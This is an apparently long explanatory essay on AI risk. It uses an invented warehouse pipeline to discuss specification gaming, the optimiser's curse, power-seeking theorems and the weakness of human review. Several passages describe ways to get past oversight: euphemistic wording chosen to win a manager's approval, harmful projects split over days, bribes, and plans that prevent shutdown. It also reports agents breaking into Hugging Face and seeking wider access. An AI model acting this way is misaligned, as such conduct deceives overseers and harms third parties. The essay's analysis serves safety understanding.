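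If the suppliers froze the scorer last year and its data doesn't include the new fine, it will keep predicting 118,000 dollars and the warehouse robots will open the valves at a loss. The agent is then the pipeline plus whoever updates the scorer. This makes the definition an awkward guide to danger, because a pipeline with a frozen scorer will still poison the river if the scorer happens to be right about this year's fines.

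### Cats and companies

Cats raise the opposite difficulty, since a cat plainly goes after mice but it is hard to say which part of it does. The example comes from a September 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, moderated by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Ngo and Yudkowsky use "consequentialist" for anything that selects actions or plans by their results, which is separate from the word's meaning in moral theory. Ngo suggested that most of a cat's consequentialism lies between its visual cortex, which recognises the mouse, and its motor cortex, which produces the signals that catch it.

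Yudkowsky replied that it is the whole cat that searches for ways to catch mice. When a cat misses, small parts all over its brain adjust, and on the next hunt they respond as a kind of stored pattern, without any search at that moment. They all push towards catching the mouse because of their shared history. He was willing to set the visual cortex aside as mostly recognition, but he called this a dangerous way to reason in general, because someone who kept setting parts aside could inspect every neuron for consequentialism and not find it.

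The parts of a company are people, who have goals, though not necessarily the company's. A clerk may want to be home by six and an accountant may want a quieter office, yet the company raises its prices when customers have nowhere else to go. A competitor can predict this, and the company satisfies the causal definition of having a goal. Someone searching for a stored goal might find a plaque that reads "Customers first", which would not explain the price increases.

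How far a group behaves as one agent seems to depend heavily on the rule that combines its members' choices. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed how much individual citizens gained from pollution, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. When the median vote decided, this cut the prediction error by 88.6 per cent compared with assuming no change. Under a scheme that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, it cut the error by 95 per cent. When one randomly chosen citizen decided, treating the country as an agent did 9.3 per cent worse than assuming no change. The simulation is a proof of concept with deliberately simple citizens, but this last result agrees with that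 of the random selector in the table above.

The company also has something the warehouse lacks. Any employee whose job includes the coolant valve could decline to open it.

### A planner for situations nobody is in

Later in the same conversation, Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be as neutral about its plans as the visual cortex is about the objects it recognises. Yudkowsky answered that this was like asking for water that isn't wet. A plan is a path to an outcome, so it is directed at a result even if the machine that produced it has no thoughts.

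Ngo then made the question more precise with a hypothetical planner that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. If the planner is given a situation that nobody is actually in, its plan is still consequentialist in the sense that it would work if the situation were real. But Ngo distinguished this planner from a system that is trying to achieve goals in the situation it is actually in. In a summary two days later, he described consequentialism as problem-solving skill plus the use of that skill to choose actions that achieve goals. The planner has to reason about means and ends, as a novelist does when plotting a bank robbery, but it doesn't choose its output as a means to anything.

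Ngo thought the difference mattered in practice because a planner with aims of its own might word its plans to manipulate the people who read them. He distinguished the part of a plan that solves the reader's problem from the part that manipulates the reader. He conceded that the two are not different in kind and that nobody could separate them cleanly, but he thought the manipulative part could be much smaller, for instance if training allowed the planner to output only a short outline. He asked whether a system might spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan.

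Ngo was also talking only about systems that can do research beyond human reach but are not vastly more capable than that. Humans depart from consistent goal-seeking in many ways, some of which depend on the culture they grew up in. He thought it plausible that early superhuman systems would too, in directions that their training encouraged.

Yudkowsky accepted that the hypothetical planner was a coherent idea and said it would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that training would reliably produce one, just as natural selection for fitness did not produce animals that explicitly aim at fitness. He also pointed out that a plan that would kill its readers in an imaginary situation might kill them in the real one. He added that a system that designs microscopic machines and spends 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal.

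Yudkowsky's other reply bears on the warehouse. He said that the planner becomes the dangerous system if someone gives it the real world as its hypothetical situation. Nothing inside it changes, and it gains no new drive or concern. Soares observed that some listeners would still see a difference, because the planner only describes plans while the dangerous system carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but answered with his remark about the one line of shell command and concluded that the planner was liable to share much of the other system's danger.

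Two steps separate Ngo's planner from the warehouse, and both take place outside the planner. The firm gives the planner a true description of the business, and `executor(best_plan)` carries out the plan it returns. By Ngo's own account, the warehouse then counts as a consequentialist, because the suppliers provide the problem-solving skill and the firm's scaffolding puts it to use. His distinction still correctly describes the proposer and the scorer, but that doesn't make the firm's use of them safe.

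Their real disagreement was over whether a very capable planner could lack aims about its own situation, which "Whether capable parts can stay free of goals" discusses. If Ngo is right, the warehouse system has one considerable advantage over a machine with goals of its own. The firm can delete the last line of the code, and neither the scorer nor the proposer will have any reason to prevent it.

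### What an inspector could find

Suppose a city inspector visits the warehouse before the robots have done anything. If she believes a goal must be stored somewhere, she will examine the four products one at a time. She will find a program that makes lists, a forecaster, a line of arithmetic and some machines that follow instructions, so she will probably sign the certificate.

More rigorous methods can lead to the same mistake. Researchers can use a diagram of causes and effects to work out whether an agent has an incentive to influence something in its surroundings. Jørgensen and colleagues explain that when this method is applied separately to each part of an actor–critic program, neither part appears to have an incentive to manipulate the state of the world. The incentive appears when the diagram shows the actor and critic as one agent.

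They also prove that the whole cannot be a non-trivial agent if each part follows a rule that stays the same however everything else works, and if the description of the whole distinguishes all the different inputs the parts could receive. This lets an inspector infer something about the whole from its parts, but it is a first theorem of its kind, and a fuller theory remains to be worked out. It does little to show that the warehouse is safe, since four frozen programs might well satisfy the conditions and, given an accurate forecast, can still drain coolant into a river. The diagram can also be drawn in more than one way, because a scorer that reads about a new fine can count either as a changed rule or as a fixed rule with one more input.

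In notes on what he took Yudkowsky to mean, Soares wrote that the consequentialism "is in the plan, not the cognition". His example was a plan for founding a start-up that would succeed nearly every time, because it included methods for sizing up competitors and putting pressure on their weak points. Such a plan is alarming no matter who or what wrote it, because its corrections keep it on target when circumstances change. If plan 3,071 contained a page on what to do when an inspector arrives, the robots would follow that page too. Inspecting the four products beforehand wouldn't reveal the plan, because the proposer doesn't write it until Monday morning.

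To find out what the warehouse system is for, an inspector would do better to disconnect the robots and experiment on the rest. She could raise a fine in the data and see which plan then scores highest, or replace the scorer and see what changes. She could also read the six lines of scaffolding that send the highest-scoring plan straight to the robots. The warehouse system is easier to examine this way than a cat or a single large network trained to do everything, because neither has a separate scorer that can be disconnected.

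## Why the action worth most dollars can be catastrophic

The argument's third premise is that, when the range of options is wide enough, the action worth the most dollars does catastrophic harm. The harm from draining coolant into a river or disconnecting a gas alarm is local, but both plans came from a list of only four thousand. A list of a hundred million would contain much stranger plans, and the selector would still return the one with the highest dollar value.

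The scorer can contribute to a catastrophe by predicting the money correctly but leaving out everything else that matters. It can also get the money wrong, in which case the selector tends to pick plans that the scorer overrates. Better forecasting would reduce these errors but not the omissions, and it might make the omissions more harmful, because a more accurate forecast identifies the most profitable crimes more reliably.

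### An accurate scorer and a longer list

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of their examples is a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers. The warehouse does the same when it earns money by poisoning a river. Goodhart's law, a related idea, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Profit may be a fair guide to how well a firm serves people when managers choose among a few ordinary plans, but a poor one when a computer searches millions of plans for the most profitable.

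An invented example shows how much the length of the list matters. Suppose the profits of harmless actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of $1 million and a standard deviation of $1 million. One action in 10,000 is harmful. Harmful actions also earn $1 million on average, but their standard deviation is $2 million, because fraud can gain or lose more money than routine maintenance. The scorer predicts every action's profit perfectly.

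With $N$ options, of which a fraction $\varepsilon$ is harmful on average, the chance that the selector picks a harmful one is

$$P = N\varepsilon \int f_h(x)\, F(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

where $f_h$ is the bell curve for harmful profits and $F(x)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen option earns less than $x$. The integral is the chance that one particular harmful option beats all the others.

| Options on the list | Harmful options, on average | Chance of selecting a harmful one |
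|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | about 0.55% |
| 4,000 | 0.4 | about 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | about 14% |
| 1 million | 100 | about 53% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | about 97% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The share of harmful options is the same in every row, so the change must come from the highest-earning options. About one harmless action in 740 earns more than 4 million dollars, compared with one harmful action in 15. Harmless actions still outnumber harmful ones above that level by about 200 to 1, because they are so much more common overall. Above 7 million dollars, harmful actions outnumber harmless ones by about 137 to 1. The two kinds are about equally common above roughly 5.8 million, which is also about what the best harmless action earns on a list of a million options. With 100 million options, the best harmless action typically earns about 6.7 million and the best harmful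 one about 8.6 million.

The parts are the same in every row. Testing the pipeline only on short lists can therefore miss the danger. A firm that tested it on fifty lists of a thousand options would have about a 75% chance of never seeing a harmful choice.

The result depends on harmful plans' profits having the larger standard deviation. If harmful and harmless plans had the same distribution of profits, the chance that the most profitable plan is harmful would stay at one in 10,000 however long the list. If harmful plans' profits varied less, longer lists would be safer. Nobody has measured these distributions for real business plans, so the table only shows what could happen. There is some reason to expect harmful plans at the top, because ignoring a constraint can't lower the best profit available to a firm, but it may not raise it much. The example also doesn't distinguish overcharging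 a customer from destroying a city.

### Errors that the selector favours

Even if the scorer's errors are unbiased, so that its estimates are too high as often as too low, the winning plan's estimate will still be too high on average, because a plan is more likely to win if its error happens to be positive. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With thirty options, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

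For longer lists there is a handy approximation. The chance that a normal error exceeds $t$ standard deviations falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$, so among $N$ options about $Ne^{-t^2/2}$ have errors that large. This number falls to one when $t = \sqrt{2\ln N}$, which suggests that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{largest error}] \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one error. For 4,000 plans the formula gives $4.1\sigma$, a little above the true value of about $3.6\sigma$. If the scorer's errors had a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, a list of 4,000 worthless plans would produce a winner with a forecast of about 72,000. The growth is slow. Going from a thousand options to a million raises the expected largest error only from about 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations.

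The curse is also weaker when the options differ more in true value, because a plan that is far better than the rest doesn't need a lucky error to score highest. In a correction to their original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

The standard remedy is to treat each figure as uncertain and adjust it towards what similar plans usually earn. If true values have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and errors have variance $\sigma^2$, an estimate $V$ becomes

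$$\hat{v} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-\mu)$$

when both distributions are normal. This produces honest forecasts, but if every plan has the same $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$, the plans stay in the same order. The selector returns the same plan with a more modest figure beside it.

The correction can change the choice when some estimates are much rougher than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave the example of ten boxes of gold coins with an estimate on each lid. One lid gives an exact count of 50. The other nine estimates have large random errors, and the highest is 60. Each of those nine boxes actually contains 45 coins, so someone who picks the highest estimate gets five fewer coins than the box with the exact count holds. Other commenters doubted how much the correction helps in practice, since it requires a sound idea of what to expect before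 seeing the estimates, and it isn't obvious where to get one.

The boxes matter for the warehouse because a scorer's errors are probably largest for plans unlike any in its data. The table above also applies to this case. Suppose that every plan is really worth 1 million dollars and that the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 million for familiar plans and 2 million for the one plan in 10,000 that is unfamiliar. The chance of selecting an unfamiliar plan again rises from 0.55 per cent to near certainty. Good results on familiar cases therefore offer little protection. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that optimisation can systematically exploit the prediction errors of a model that is highly accurate on its training data.

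### Heavy tails

With normally distributed errors, the curse mostly means that the selected plan is worth less than its forecast. A longer list still tends to produce a better plan. That tendency can fail when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. Formally, the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$.

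*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models an option's score as $U = V + X$, its true value plus an independent error, and examines the average true value of options that score above a very high threshold. If the error has sufficiently light tails and the true value has no upper limit, this average grows without bound as the threshold rises. If the error has heavy tails and the true value has much lighter ones, then under some further technical conditions the average falls back to that of an option picked at random. An enormous score is then almost always due to an enormous error, so it is almost no evidence that the option is good.

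They also simulated a selector like the warehouse's. They drew up to 65,536 options, kept the one with the highest score and repeated this 100 times for each list length. With normal errors, the winner's true value rose steadily as the list grew. In five of the six combinations they tried with moderately heavy-tailed errors, the true value rose at first and then began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 options. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, selection never raised the winner's true value significantly.

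Light tails alone do not guarantee a good result, because the theorem also requires errors to be independent of true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a bell curve around zero, and the scorer is exactly right about the very good and very bad options but wildly wrong about the mediocre ones. The highest scores then all go to mediocre options, for much the same reason that harmful actions get the top scores on long lists.

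*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more reassuring result about picking the best of $n$ samples. If the tails of the scores shrink at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$, up to constants, the winning score grows no faster than roughly $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. This bound covers some moderately heavy tails, and it means the winning score can't grow as quickly as it can under some training methods. But the bound applies only to the score, which could still consist mostly of error, and it doesn't cover the heavy-tailed distributions in the simulation.

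Researchers don't yet know whether real scorers have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are programs that score text by how likely people are to prefer it, and found their scores consistent with light tails. Errors in dollar estimates may have heavier tails, since financial returns are known for theirs. A firm could cap the scorer's output at some maximum, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading program would then have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

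### Turner's case against optimising for a grader

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner thinks the trouble lies in the design itself, in which one part proposes plans, another grades them, and the whole system is built to achieve the highest grade. An adversarial input is one that gets a grade it doesn't deserve, such as a plan whose wording would manipulate a simulated human judge into approving it. Some possible plans are almost certainly adversarial, and searching for the highest grade favors them. Turner doubts that anyone will build a grader without such weaknesses, so he considers the design doomed.

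His alternative is an agent that values the outcome itself, such as producing diamonds. An agent that values diamonds has a reason to avoid plans that would merely fool it into expecting them, because those plans produce none. An agent that wants a high grade for diamond production lacks that reason, because those plans still earn it a high grade.

One critic replied that useful AI systems will have to plan, so researchers must learn to get the benefits of planning without the danger. Turner answered that he had no objection to planning itself, only to optimising a grader's output, because this forces designers to solve "ridiculously hard subproblems", such as making a grader robust over a range of plans that grows exponentially with their length. Others thought he had only moved the difficulty, because if programmers give an agent slightly wrong values, it may consider a plan clever when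 they consider it an error. They also suggested that his argument works only against simple graders that never change.

The warehouse's scorer is a simple grader that never has to change, so it is close to the case where Turner's argument is strongest. The risk is somewhat lower here, though, because the selector only compares the plans it receives, and a proposer that writes four thousand sensible paragraphs without seeing the scores may never include one that the scorer rates far too highly. The risk increases if the firm makes an obvious upgrade by letting the proposer revise its plans to raise their scores. A plan might then include hundreds of sales of the same pallet to a subsidiary, because high sales usually meant high profits in the scorer's data.

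That plan would waste money, and a warehouse that kept choosing such plans would go bankrupt before it could do much damage to anyone else. Errors alone are therefore rather unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They are more dangerous when they concern harm, for example when the scorer underestimates the chance of a fine and so gives an unprofitable crime the highest score. Otherwise, an accurate scorer is more alarming than an inaccurate one.

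### Money, control and staying in operation

An accurate scorer leads to catastrophe only if a catastrophic plan is the most profitable one. The main reason to suspect that this can happen is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. Steve Omohundro described several such intermediate goals in 2008, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, and Nick Bostrom later developed the idea. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

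The dollar scorer and the tree scorer from the previous section give different scores to selling customers' fish to buy saplings, but both would give high scores to many other plans. Buying the competitor's land at half price brings in money and provides somewhere to plant trees. Both would also favor plans that keep the robots running during a power cut or prevent the city from shutting the warehouse down. None of these plans requires any component to have a drive for survival. If the owners are likely to switch the system off in March, the forecast excludes the dollars it would have earned from April onwards, and a plan that prevents the shutdown adds them back.

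The scorer counts only money gained within the one-year forecast period, which limits how much gaining control can raise a plan's score. For example, control that brings in money only in the fifth year adds nothing to the score.

A recent incident provides some evidence of convergence in AI agents. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, said in September that the agents had also worked hard to get better internet access, often on the grounds that it might be generally useful to the group. These agents were trained language models that reasoned about their own situation, so the incident is stronger evidence for the general hypothesis than for the claim about harmless parts.

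### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and several co-authors tried to formalize instrumental convergence. They considered simple worlds with finitely many states, where an agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward. A state's power is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. In worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions have an optimal policy under which the agent keeps its options open and avoids being switched off.

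This isn't true by definition. The same work includes a small world in which one move leads to more power than another (3/4 versus 2/3) but is optimal less often.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Their simplest illustration uses the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right he can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A fruit gets the 10 in four of them, so a Pac-Man who maximises value goes right and survives in two thirds of the cases.

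The general theorem concerns any rule that chooses between a set of outcomes $A$ and a set $B$, depending on some parameter $\theta$ such as a list of values. Swapping the values among the outcomes gives the variants of $\theta$. Suppose that whenever a variant leads the rule to favour $A$, there are $n$ ways of swapping its values that lead the rule to favour $B$ instead, and that these swaps never produce the same variant twice. The rule is then retargetable, and

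$$\#\{\text{variants that favour } B\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\text{variants that favour } A\}$$

In Pac-Man, $n$ is 2. If going right led to 500 outcomes like the single one on the left, staying alive would be best for at least 500 times as many variants as dying would be.

The proof works by counting, which makes the theorem very general but also limits what it shows. The theorem covers rules that maximise value, rules that minimise it, a rule that picks an outcome at random, and quantilisation, a milder form of selection explained in "Ways to make the combined system safer". A Pac-Man who picks his outcome at random also survives two times in three, because two of the three outcomes require him to be alive.

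The pipeline appears to fit the theorem well. Replacing the dollar scorer with the tree scorer redirects the whole warehouse, which is roughly what Turner and Tadepalli mean by retargeting. They also suggest that better learning programs are more retargetable. For example, an older program called DQN never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult video game, so changing its reward could not have sent it elsewhere. A program that explores well can be sent to many places. Turner and Tadepalli expect the same of advanced agents in the real world, but they call this speculation.

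The theorem alone does not prove the third premise. "Most" means most ways of rearranging values among outcomes, but nobody chooses a scorer by shuffling values. The firm chose dollars, which could be an exception. For dollars, a simpler and better argument is that control over suppliers, rivals and regulators is often worth money. "Power" in the theorem also means access to many outcomes, which an agent can have without harming anyone, as when Pac-Man avoids a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world, and they list cases where their results give no cause for concern, including an AI that shares human interests.

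### Powerful plans and the game of chess

Two writers on AI safety, Raymond Arnold and John Wentworth, place the danger even earlier, before the system chooses anything. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Arnold paraphrases a conversation in which Wentworth asks him to imagine a list of every possible plan to cure cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans would fail. Most of those that would work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything, and most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to people. Human values are complicated, so a plan rarely respects all of them unless somebody has managed to specify them in the search.

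Wentworth's list has no agent in it. He thinks the difficulty is in searching for a plan that is both powerful and harmless, and that people are mistaken to look for the problem in the AI that decides or acts. Arnold imagines an optimistic researcher who promises to read the plans and reject the unfriendly ones. He doubts that she could always recognise an unfriendly plan, and she might have to read a great many plans before she found a good one. Wentworth adds that people tend to imagine asking for a hundred plans and finding half of them reasonable, when the number of possible plans is exponentially large.

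This supports the third premise by giving a reason to expect harmful plans among the most effective ones. But it applies to the list of all possible plans, and no real proposer samples evenly from that list. A program trained on ordinary business plans will mostly write ordinary business plans. The earlier table's figure of one harmful action in 10,000 depends on the proposer, and a different proposer could make it one in ten or one in a billion.

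A commenter on the conversation made a sharper objection. If "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", the argument has the same structure but its conclusion is false. Chess programs search enormous numbers of moves, evaluate the results and beat every grandmaster without acquiring any resources. The commenter granted that the argument might well be right about taking over the galaxy, but it gives no account of where curing cancer or founding a billion-dollar company falls between that and winning at chess.

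Others suggested that chess differs because it is isolated from the rest of the world, whereas a company has to deal with people. Another explanation was that programmers can describe every legal move and confine the search to those. A sufficiently powerful system with unrestricted actions might win in other ways, such as by drugging its opponent. One commenter imagined an adviser that recommended asking the grandmaster about his recent trip to Madrid, to let him know that his affair there was no longer a secret. The original commenter agreed that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would be dangerous, but thought this missed the point, which was whether the first systems able to do a useful task will be dangerous. Chess shows that some demanding tasks don't require a dangerous system.

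A chess program's proposer can suggest only chess moves, so its selector can take the highest-scoring one without endangering the opponent, even if the scorer is superhuman. The warehouse's proposer writes in plain English, which can describe almost anything, including blackmail. If the firm restricted it to a menu of prices and shelf arrangements, the warehouse would be much more like chess. It would also earn less, because the menu would leave out many profitable plans, including some ethical ones.

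### Don't fines already count?

An economist might object that an accurate dollar figure already subtracts fines, compensation and lost customers, so the most profitable plan should usually be tolerable.

This is partly right, and it is why the dollar scorer rejected the sale of the customers' frozen goods. A simple formula shows when such costs are enough. Let $G$ be the gain from a harmful plan, $p$ the chance that the firm has to pay a penalty within the forecast year, $F$ the size of the penalty, $K$ the most that the firm is able to pay and $L$ the expected loss of business. The plan's score is

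$$G - p \cdot \min(F, K) - L$$

and the plan is unprofitable when this is below zero. Penalties deter when victims or inspectors find the harm quickly and the firm can afford to pay for it.

Harm that nobody detects costs the firm nothing. If a night of dumping gains the firm 200,000 dollars and inspectors catch one night in twenty, the fine has to exceed 4 million dollars to make dumping unprofitable. The forecast also ends too early to include harm that takes years to appear, such as a cancer caused by a solvent, or a lawsuit that ends in the third year.

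Limited liability causes trouble when the possible harm is much larger than what the firm owns. Suppose a plan gains 3 million dollars but has a one in ten chance of an explosion that would cost other people 500 million. The expected harm is 50 million. If the firm owns only 8 million, its expected payment is 0.8 million, and the plan still scores 2.2 million. An explosion ten times as large would not change the score, because the firm has nothing more to lose. The deterrent therefore gets weaker relative to the harm as the harm grows.

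A plan can also include steps that reduce $p$. If a plan has an even chance of incurring a fine of 2 million dollars, the expected fine is 1 million. A bribe of 100,000 that lowers the chance to one in twenty cuts the expected fine by 900,000, so the plan scores higher with the bribe. The larger the fine, the more the bribe saves. A selector that compares enough versions of a plan will tend to find the cheapest way to avoid each penalty, unless bribery carries a large enough risk.

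How a penalty varies with an action's earnings may matter more than its average size. In the example with the bell curves, suppose penalties take 2 million dollars from every harmful action, so that the average harmful action loses 1 million instead of gaining it. The chance of selecting a harmful action then drops from near certainty to a little under half with 100 million options, but is still above 90 per cent with a billion. Suppose instead that the courts recover half of whatever a harmful action earns above the average of 1 million. The best harmful actions then earn no more than equally exceptional harmless ones, and the chance of selecting a harmful action stays near one in 10,000 however many options there are.

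All of this assumes that courts and inspectors continue to function. A plan that disabled them would score higher because it would remove the penalty for everything else in the plan. A cold-storage firm with some robots and one bank account could perhaps bribe an inspector, but it could hardly disable a country's courts, so the third premise is probably false for the warehouse as described. The premise is more plausible if the proposer could write a workable plan to disable the courts and the executor could carry it out.

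## From advice to action, and who joins the parts

The fourth premise is that the executor carries out the choice without an effective check. So far the warehouse has had no check. If the firm had kept `report` as the last line of its program, a manager would have read the plan to drain coolant into the river and rejected it. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how reliably the manager catches bad plans, and on whether the firm has reasons to do without her.

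### What the manager adds

The manager is the only one who both reads the plan and can stop it. She also adds delay. The computers finish in minutes, but she is in a meeting until two, and in the meantime someone may call to say that the city is testing the river this week. Delay matters most for plans that nobody can undo. She also has information that the scorer lacks, such as a fine that the council announced yesterday. And she may swim in the river, which would give her a reason to care about it apart from money.

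Refusal is weaker than it looks, though, because the firm still needs a plan. When she rejects plan 3,071, the computer shows her the runner-up, which is to disconnect the gas alarm. If she rejects that, it shows her the next one. The firm ends up carrying out the highest-scoring plan that she doesn't reject. Suppose the top fifty plans are all harmful, and she recognises 95 per cent of harmful plans, with each miss independent of the others. The chance that she approves one before she reaches the first harmless plan is

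$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

If only the top plan were harmful, the same manager would let it through one time in twenty. So how well she protects against harm depends on how many harmful plans score higher than the best harmless one, and that number may grow as the list gets longer.

### Where her review fails

Some plans are too complex to check. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and predicts that you will lose the game without it. Its explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a numerical rating. You can follow or ignore the advice, but you can't review it. He gives a similar example from medicine, in which a planner recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, and nobody can confirm that the protein will fold as predicted.

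People can sometimes check an answer without following the reasoning behind it. Mathematicians and programmers took decades to show that twenty moves always suffice to solve a Rubik's cube, but anyone can test a particular solution by turning the cube. Business plans vary in how easy they are to check. The coolant plan was easy to reject because it described the harm it would do. But a plan to renegotiate forty contracts at once might leave a hospital with nowhere to keep its vaccines, even though no sentence in the plan mentions this.

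The natural remedy is to require a clear explanation with every plan, but then the wording of the explanation can start to affect which plan wins. In the warehouse, this depends on how the supplier trains the scorer. The figure of 118,000 dollars for the coolant plan is a forecast of what the firm would gain *if it carried out the plan*, so persuasive wording adds nothing to it. Now suppose the supplier retrains the scorer every month on the firm's own records, which list each plan shown to the manager and the money that followed. Rejected plans earned nothing. An accurate scorer will then predict

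$$\text{score} = P(\text{she approves} \mid \text{wording}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{dollars} \mid \text{the robots carry it out}]$$

The plan might have a 2 per cent chance of approval if it is worded as "drain the old coolant into the river at night", for a score of 2,360. The chance might rise to 60 per cent if it is worded as "discharge spent coolant through the existing outfall outside working hours", for a score of 70,800. That beats the price rise, which scores 63,000 even if she is certain to approve it. (These figures are invented too.) Nobody has to ask for a euphemism, because if the proposer includes both wordings among its four thousand plans, the selector will pick the one she is more likely to approve.

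Leaving out a fact can hide a problem in a plan at least as well as a euphemism does. One online commenter imagined an oracle that writes a plan for a drone delivery company, including gifts to a future mayor. The plan is more likely to succeed if it doesn't mention that the gifts are illegal, because the company would skip that step if it knew.

The manager may also face too many decisions to consider each one properly. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, a program in which a language model writes and runs commands on a programmer's computer. For a long time, the programmer was asked to approve commands one by one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. The company also hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session,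 it replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

An automatic check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The humans stopped only six that it missed. These figures come from Anthropic, which makes both the check and the program. The testers also had little to lose in an artificial environment, so programmers protecting their own files may well do better. Anthropic also reports that when Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, which suggests that people don't approve everything by reflex. A warehouse manager who reads one plan a day is probably a much better check than one who has to approve every valve separately.

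### A pipeline that runs every morning

The original story contains one choice, but a real firm would run the code in a loop. Each morning the proposer would receive a new description of the business, including the previous day's results.

This makes the system much more likely to complete a plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of working. If the robots carry on after a failed step, the whole plan works with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35 per cent. If the pipeline detects each failure and can retry that step once, each step works 99 per cent of the time and the plan works about 90 per cent of the time. The proposer and the scorer are equally capable in both cases. Checking the results replaces some of the foresight that a single plan would need, so a looping pipeline can work with less capable parts.

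A system that replans can work around opposition as it would any other obstacle, without any of its parts being hostile. If a neighbour blocks the outfall on Monday night, Tuesday's description includes a blocked outfall, and the proposer lists ways around it.

Repetition also gradually corrects mistakes, but only those that cost the firm money. If a plan earns less than its forecast and the supplier updates the scorer, similar plans will score lower in future. Harm to the river never appears in the accounts, so no update corrects it.

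Daily planning can make the manager's job harder. A single plan to "buy a pump, rent a hose, and empty the coolant tank into the river" would alarm her. Spread over three mornings, the same project starts with a pump and a hose, which she would approve without hesitation.

Earnings also accumulate. If the firm starts with 500,000 dollars and reinvests everything at a return of 2 per cent a week, it has about 1.4 million after a year and 11 million after three. Few businesses could sustain nearly that rate, since a cold store eventually runs out of customers. But growth matters to the argument because the third premise is probably false for a firm with some robots and one bank account, and a firm that keeps spending its profits on more computers, robots and land may not stay that small. The one-year forecast doesn't prevent this, because each morning's forecast covers a new year, and any purchase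 that pays for itself within twelve months can still be chosen.

### What robots add to a bank account

Software that can spend money can already affect the physical world in many of the ways a body would allow. It can order goods, rent buildings and hire a contractor to open a valve.

Unlike the warehouse's robots, though, a contractor told to empty coolant into a river may refuse or call the council. Hiring people therefore restores some of the human check that the firm removed. The check is unreliable, because a driver delivering a sealed drum doesn't know what is in it, and the pipeline could send the job to several contractors until one agreed. Using robots removes even this partial check and lets the system run with fewer people. If robots can repair the computers and the other robots, a strike or mass resignation would no longer stop the system.

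In other respects, robots are the easier executor to control. They stay in one place, they are expensive to copy, and someone can usually cut their power.

### Who would take the manager out

Karnofsky expected software to go on giving advice because he thought most software already did. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts directly. A computer reallocates memory without asking permission, a car adjusts its fuel mixture without first suggesting the change, and factory robots do the work themselves instead of guiding workers with blinking bracelets. In his view, people notice the small part of software that interacts with them and forget the rest.

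Gwern gives an economic reason to expect the human step to disappear. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Suppose the warehouse's computers need two minutes to write and score the plans, and the manager needs thirty to read the winner. Computers ten times as fast would reduce the total from 32 minutes to 30.2, while removing the manager would reduce it to 2. With the faster computers, removing her would make the process about 150 times faster instead of 16, so the incentive to remove her grows as the AI improves.

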